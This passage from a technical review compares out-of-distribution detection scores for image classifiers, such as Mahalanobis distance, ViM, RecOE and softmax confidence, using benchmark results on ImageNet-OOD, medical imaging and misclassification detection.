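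*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) identifies both problems as basic failures of feature scores. The paper demonstrates the loss of information with a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks). The network classified 95% of test images correctly, but the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the features of dog and cat images overlapped almost entirely.

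Even when the features contain the distinction, variation in unrelated directions can hide it from a distance score. Suppose 1,000 independent feature directions each have a variance of 1. The squared distance of familiar images from the mean then averages about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 45. If unfamiliar images differ only by a shift of five standard deviations in one direction, their squared distance is only about 25 higher on average. The distance would have an AUROC of about 65%, although that single direction would separate the images almost perfectly.

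Li and colleagues measured the two problems by training a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar features from four ImageNet networks, which a real detector could not do. They treat the errors that this "oracle" still made as a limit on every feature score. The limit is not strict, because a distance can separate some features that a linear classifier cannot. For example, if the familiar features were at −1 and 1 and the unfamiliar ones at 0, no single cut-off would separate them, but distance from the nearest familiar cluster would.

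Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the principal components that best revealed each unfamiliar dataset raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. On the two ViTs, this nearly closed the gap to the oracle, so most of the distance's avoidable errors there came from irrelevant directions. But the useful directions differed between datasets. On the smaller ViT, the components chosen for one set of new objects made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

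### Distance and the probability of being unfamiliar

Li and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from these failures. A feature score measures whether an image's features are far from those of the training images, but a user wants to know whether the image came from some other distribution. By Bayes' rule, the answer depends on a ratio:

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

A score fitted only to familiar images contains no information about the numerator of the likelihood ratio, the density of unfamiliar images. Suppose a single feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for familiar images and on 2 for unfamiliar ones. Distance from the familiar mean ranks −3 and 3 as equally unfamiliar, although a value of −3 almost certainly comes from a familiar image. The distance has an AUROC of 85.5%, compared with 92.1% for the ratio. But using the ratio requires knowing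 that unfamiliar images tend to have higher values.

A model that describes familiar features more accurately can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues modelled the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 as one Gaussian cluster per class, as the Mahalanobis distance does. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike, the model fitted the familiar features less and less well, but detection steadily improved.

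The argument rules out a guarantee, but the scores can still be useful. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such methods sometimes get reasonable benchmark results, and that pretraining on many classes generally helps. Mahalanobis++ also did well on most of Müller and Hein's networks without using any unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues compared their oracle with the ordinary and relative Mahalanobis distances, ViM and three logit scores, but not with Mahalanobis++, so better scaling might close part of the gap they attribute to missing examples. Their evidence for lost information is harder to rebut. They estimate that even in a very large network trained on internet-scale data, overlapping features lower AUROC by more than five points on new ImageNet-like objects.

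### Training with examples of unfamiliar images

One partial answer is to give the network some unfamiliar images during training. RecOE, the method in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fine-tunes a trained classifier while learning two subspaces, one for familiar features and one for the features of example outliers. Training makes each group easy to reconstruct from its own subspace and hard to reconstruct from the other. The score is the difference between the two squared residuals, computed from normalised features:

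RecOE = (error in the outlier subspace) − (error in the familiar subspace)

A higher score means a more familiar image. Like the ratio in Bayes' rule, the score compares two explanations of the image, but the outliers only approximate the unfamiliar inputs the detector will receive later.

With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and outliers from ImageNet-21K, RecOE had an average FPR95 of 36.32%, compared with 49.54% for Mahalanobis++ and 75.23% for softmax confidence. The average hides large differences, shown here as FPR95 in percent:

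| Test images | Mahalanobis++ | RecOE |
|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD | 71.16 | 41.18 |
| Far-OOD | 27.93 | 31.46 |
| iNaturalist | 50.15 | 7.85 |
| SUN | 66.23 | 30.67 |
| Places | 76.08 | 51.69 |
| Textures | 5.71 | 55.08 |

RecOE helped most where feature scores are usually weak, but it lost most of the ability to detect textures. ImageNet-21K contains many plants, so the result on iNaturalist may come partly from training on similar images. The fine-tuned classifier was also more accurate than the one behind the Mahalanobis++ results (75.69% versus 68.72%), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score.

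RecOE requires a second dataset and four passes of fine-tuning, which took nearly five hours in total on two graphics cards. A version that freezes the network and learns only the subspaces takes about a tenth of the time per pass. Its FPR95 was 46.78% and its AUROC was 88.18%, barely above the 88.14% of Mahalanobis++. Most of RecOE's gain therefore depends on changing the features, as one would expect if the original features lacked some of the necessary information.

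The choice of training outliers also matters. Ordinary outlier exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain about the outliers. When both the familiar classes and the outliers came from ImageNet-1K, RecOE had a worse AUROC than this method (80.78% against 85.78%) but a better FPR95 (63.57% against 69.17%). In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards, porcupines and an explicit "other" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters or mice.

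Training on outliers can also make the classifier less accurate. Li and colleagues found that ordinary outlier exposure reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. The RecOE results include accuracy only on ordinary test images.

### Unfamiliar images with confident predictions

Softmax confidence fails whenever an unfamiliar image produces strong evidence for one class but not for the others. In *OpenMIBOOD*, a benchmark of medical images, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to name the instrument in frames from gallbladder operations. When it predicted "grasper" on familiar frames, its average confidence was 79.07%. On frames from robotic kidney surgery on pigs, which used different instruments, its average confidence in that label was 94.04%.

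The features of the robotic frames clustered near those of graspers, and the classifier seems to have used the grasper class for instruments that didn't fit its other classes. Scores based on logits or probabilities had an average AUROC of 33.71% on these frames, which is worse than chance (50%). A feature score can still help if the features have an unusual component that the logits ignore. Averaged over this dataset and two others with different instruments, Residual had an AUROC of 76.99%, compared with 50.16% for softmax confidence.

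Some reported cases of misplaced confidence are less convincing. Li and colleagues found that logit scores did no better than chance on the "striped" category of Textures, and they present this as a failure on unfamiliar images. But according to Bitterwolf and colleagues, images in that category often show zebra stripes, and zebra is an ImageNet class, so high confidence on those images may be correct.

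A test on text has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its uncertainty scores accepted more than 95% of examples from the SNLI dataset, but SNLI poses the same question with the same three answers. The scores also accepted about 92% of examples from QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences that may answer them. The QNLI result is stronger evidence that the scores miss unfamiliar inputs, because the task is different.

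### Familiar objects in an unfamiliar style

Feature scores can make the opposite mistake and reject an image that the classifier labels correctly. Results on Textures suggest that this happens often. About 20% of the images in the version that Wang and colleagues used show ImageNet objects. A detector that responded only to unknown objects would accept 95% of those images at the usual threshold, so its FPR95 would be at least 19%. On BiT, Residual had an FPR95 of 11.16%, so it must have rejected many images of familiar objects, probably because they are extreme close-ups.

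Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD* to separate new objects from new styles. It contains 31,807 photographs from 637 classes of ImageNet-21K. The original ImageNet photographs came from the same collection process, so the two sets should differ only in their subjects. The researchers removed classes above or below an ImageNet class in the category tree, then spent 20 hours choosing classes by eye and six more removing mislabelled images. They also left out all living things, because the category tree handles them inconsistently.

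They tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, for five of the scores. In the first two columns, the familiar images are ordinary ImageNet photographs. In the last two, they are cartoons, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet objects from ImageNet-R, and black-and-white sketches of ImageNet objects.

| Score | OpenImage-O against photographs | ImageNet-OOD against photographs | ImageNet-OOD against renditions | ImageNet-OOD against sketches |
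|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 | 31.8 |

ViM beat softmax confidence by 4.3 points on OpenImage-O but had no lead on ImageNet-OOD. In the last two columns, every result is below 50%, so a photograph of an unknown object usually scored as more familiar than a drawing of a known one. This problem was worst for ViM and Mahalanobis. A drawing can keep the patterns that identify a dog while its lines and flat colours shift the features in directions where photographs vary little. These shifts may hardly affect the logits, but they increase ViM's residual and the Mahalanobis distance.

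Yang and colleagues found that ViM and energy flagged renditions more readily than new objects even when the two were similarly far from ImageNet. They measured each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet photograph, using a separate network that had learned from other images without labels.

A feature score can react to a small change that doesn't matter for the label, as one image shows. A ResNet-50 still labelled a photograph of an ostrich correctly, with 98% confidence, after the photograph was zoomed in. Softmax confidence still ranked the zoomed-in version as more familiar than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD images. ViM ranked the original as more familiar than 99% of those images, but the zoomed-in version as more familiar than only 61.6%. This is only a single example.

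Some of this sensitivity exists before training. In ResNet-50 networks with random weights, the scores tended to flag blurred images and accept noisy ones, although these networks had learned no classes. On ImageNet-OOD, the scores stayed near 50%, as they should.

These results come from convolutional networks without extra pretraining, where ViM and Mahalanobis are often weak, and the comparison predates Mahalanobis++. Flagging a drawing is a false alarm for someone collecting new kinds of object, but it may be useful to an engineer who wants to know that a camera has changed.

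### Mistakes on familiar images

Softmax confidence has a clear advantage in catching wrong predictions on familiar images. Many of these mistakes happen when an image fits two classes almost equally well, like the terrier with equal logits for two breeds. Confidence is low on such an image, but its residual can be zero because the residual contains no information about classes.

Krumpl and colleagues measured this difference on their 56 ResNet-50 models by comparing softmax confidence with KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training features, and GRAM, which checks statistics of the features in many layers. The table gives average AUROC in percent.

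| Comparison | Softmax confidence | KNN | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct against wrong predictions, familiar images only | 84.75 | 63.15 | 50.03 |
| Correctly classified familiar images against unfamiliar ones | 90.72 | 89.13 | 89.67 |
| Wrongly classified familiar images against unfamiliar ones | 67.70 | 83.96 | 89.66 |

GRAM contains essentially no information about whether a prediction is right, and KNN contains little. Yet softmax confidence was slightly better than both at separating unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones. It does worse on the standard measure only because it gives low scores to familiar images that the network misclassifies.

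The overall AUROC is an average of the last two rows, weighted by the classifier's accuracy. At an accuracy of 76%, typical for a standard ResNet-50, it is about 85% for softmax confidence and 88% for KNN. Despite KNN's higher overall AUROC, a user who wants to reject wrong predictions has no reason to prefer it based on these figures.

In the ImageNet-OOD study, Yang and colleagues tested how well the same detectors accepted correctly classified images while rejecting both misclassified images and new objects. Softmax confidence led with an AUROC of 86.9%, followed by maximum logit at 84.1%, energy at 83.1%, ViM at 82.5% and Mahalanobis at 65.9% (four other scores are omitted here). It also led when the familiar images were renditions or sketches.

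They traced maximum logit's small advantage at finding new objects to the familiar images the network had misclassified. Maximum logit ranked these images higher than confidence did, but the two scores ranked the new objects almost identically. Xia and Bouganis had found the same pattern for energy.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that simple scores based on class probabilities dominated misclassification detection on both VGG-13, a convolutional network, and vision transformers. But when the task was to detect unfamiliar images, reconstruction and residual scores were among the best on fine-tuned vision transformers.

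The same sensitivity to ambiguity makes softmax confidence a worse detector when every familiar image should be accepted. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects that each have their own class, so more than one label is correct and confidence is low, even though the photographs are in-distribution. Li and colleagues found that logit scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

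### Medical images

Feature scores can have a much larger lead outside everyday photographs. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 post-hoc scores on three medical classifiers. The first sorts small crops of tumour tissue into dividing cells, lookalikes and everything else. The second identifies surgical instruments, and the third distinguishes brain scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. The table gives AUROC in percent on near-OOD images, such as other tumour types, different instruments, and brains with strokes or tumours.

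| Score | Tumour tissue | Surgery | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 55.90 | 50.16 | 53.50 | 53.19 |
| Energy | 56.85 | 40.18 | 49.39 | 48.81 |
| Mahalanobis | 63.21 | 76.48 | 96.15 | 78.61 |
| Residual | 65.78 | 76.99 | 96.70 | 79.82 |
| ViM | 62.67 | 81.14 | 98.40 | 80.74 |
| Mahalanobis over all layers | 91.84 | 97.11 | 99.46 | 96.14 |

Softmax confidence was barely better than guessing. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less than everyday photographs and that the classifiers have few classes, both of which may leave familiar features more tightly grouped. With only two classes, confidence also depends on just the difference between two logits, and so on a single direction in feature space. A brain tumour could change the features in every perpendicular direction without affecting confidence. The number of classes can't fully explain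 the results, because the tissue classifier has only three and Residual gained much less there.

Much of the lead probably comes from detecting changes in appearance. The score in the last row combines distances from every layer, including early ones that respond to edges and colours. It separated one set of tumour images almost perfectly when the species, scanner and laboratory all differed from those in training. When only the tumour type differed, its performance dropped sharply. It also had an advantage that most scores lack, because its layer weights were set using both familiar and unfamiliar images.

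Adding logits to the residual, as ViM does, had mixed effects. On surgical frames with moderate smoke, energy had an AUROC of only 23.74%, and Gutbrod and colleagues report that this made ViM worse than Residual. But in their average over moderate and heavy smoke, ViM scored higher, at 72.39% against 57.12%. On images from bowel examinations and eye surgery, which differ far more from the training frames, Residual reached only 57.31%, ViM 55.34% and softmax confidence 32.51%.

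These tests don't measure whether the scores catch wrong diagnoses on familiar scans. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite another medical benchmark in which no score beat softmax confidence across all sources of failure.
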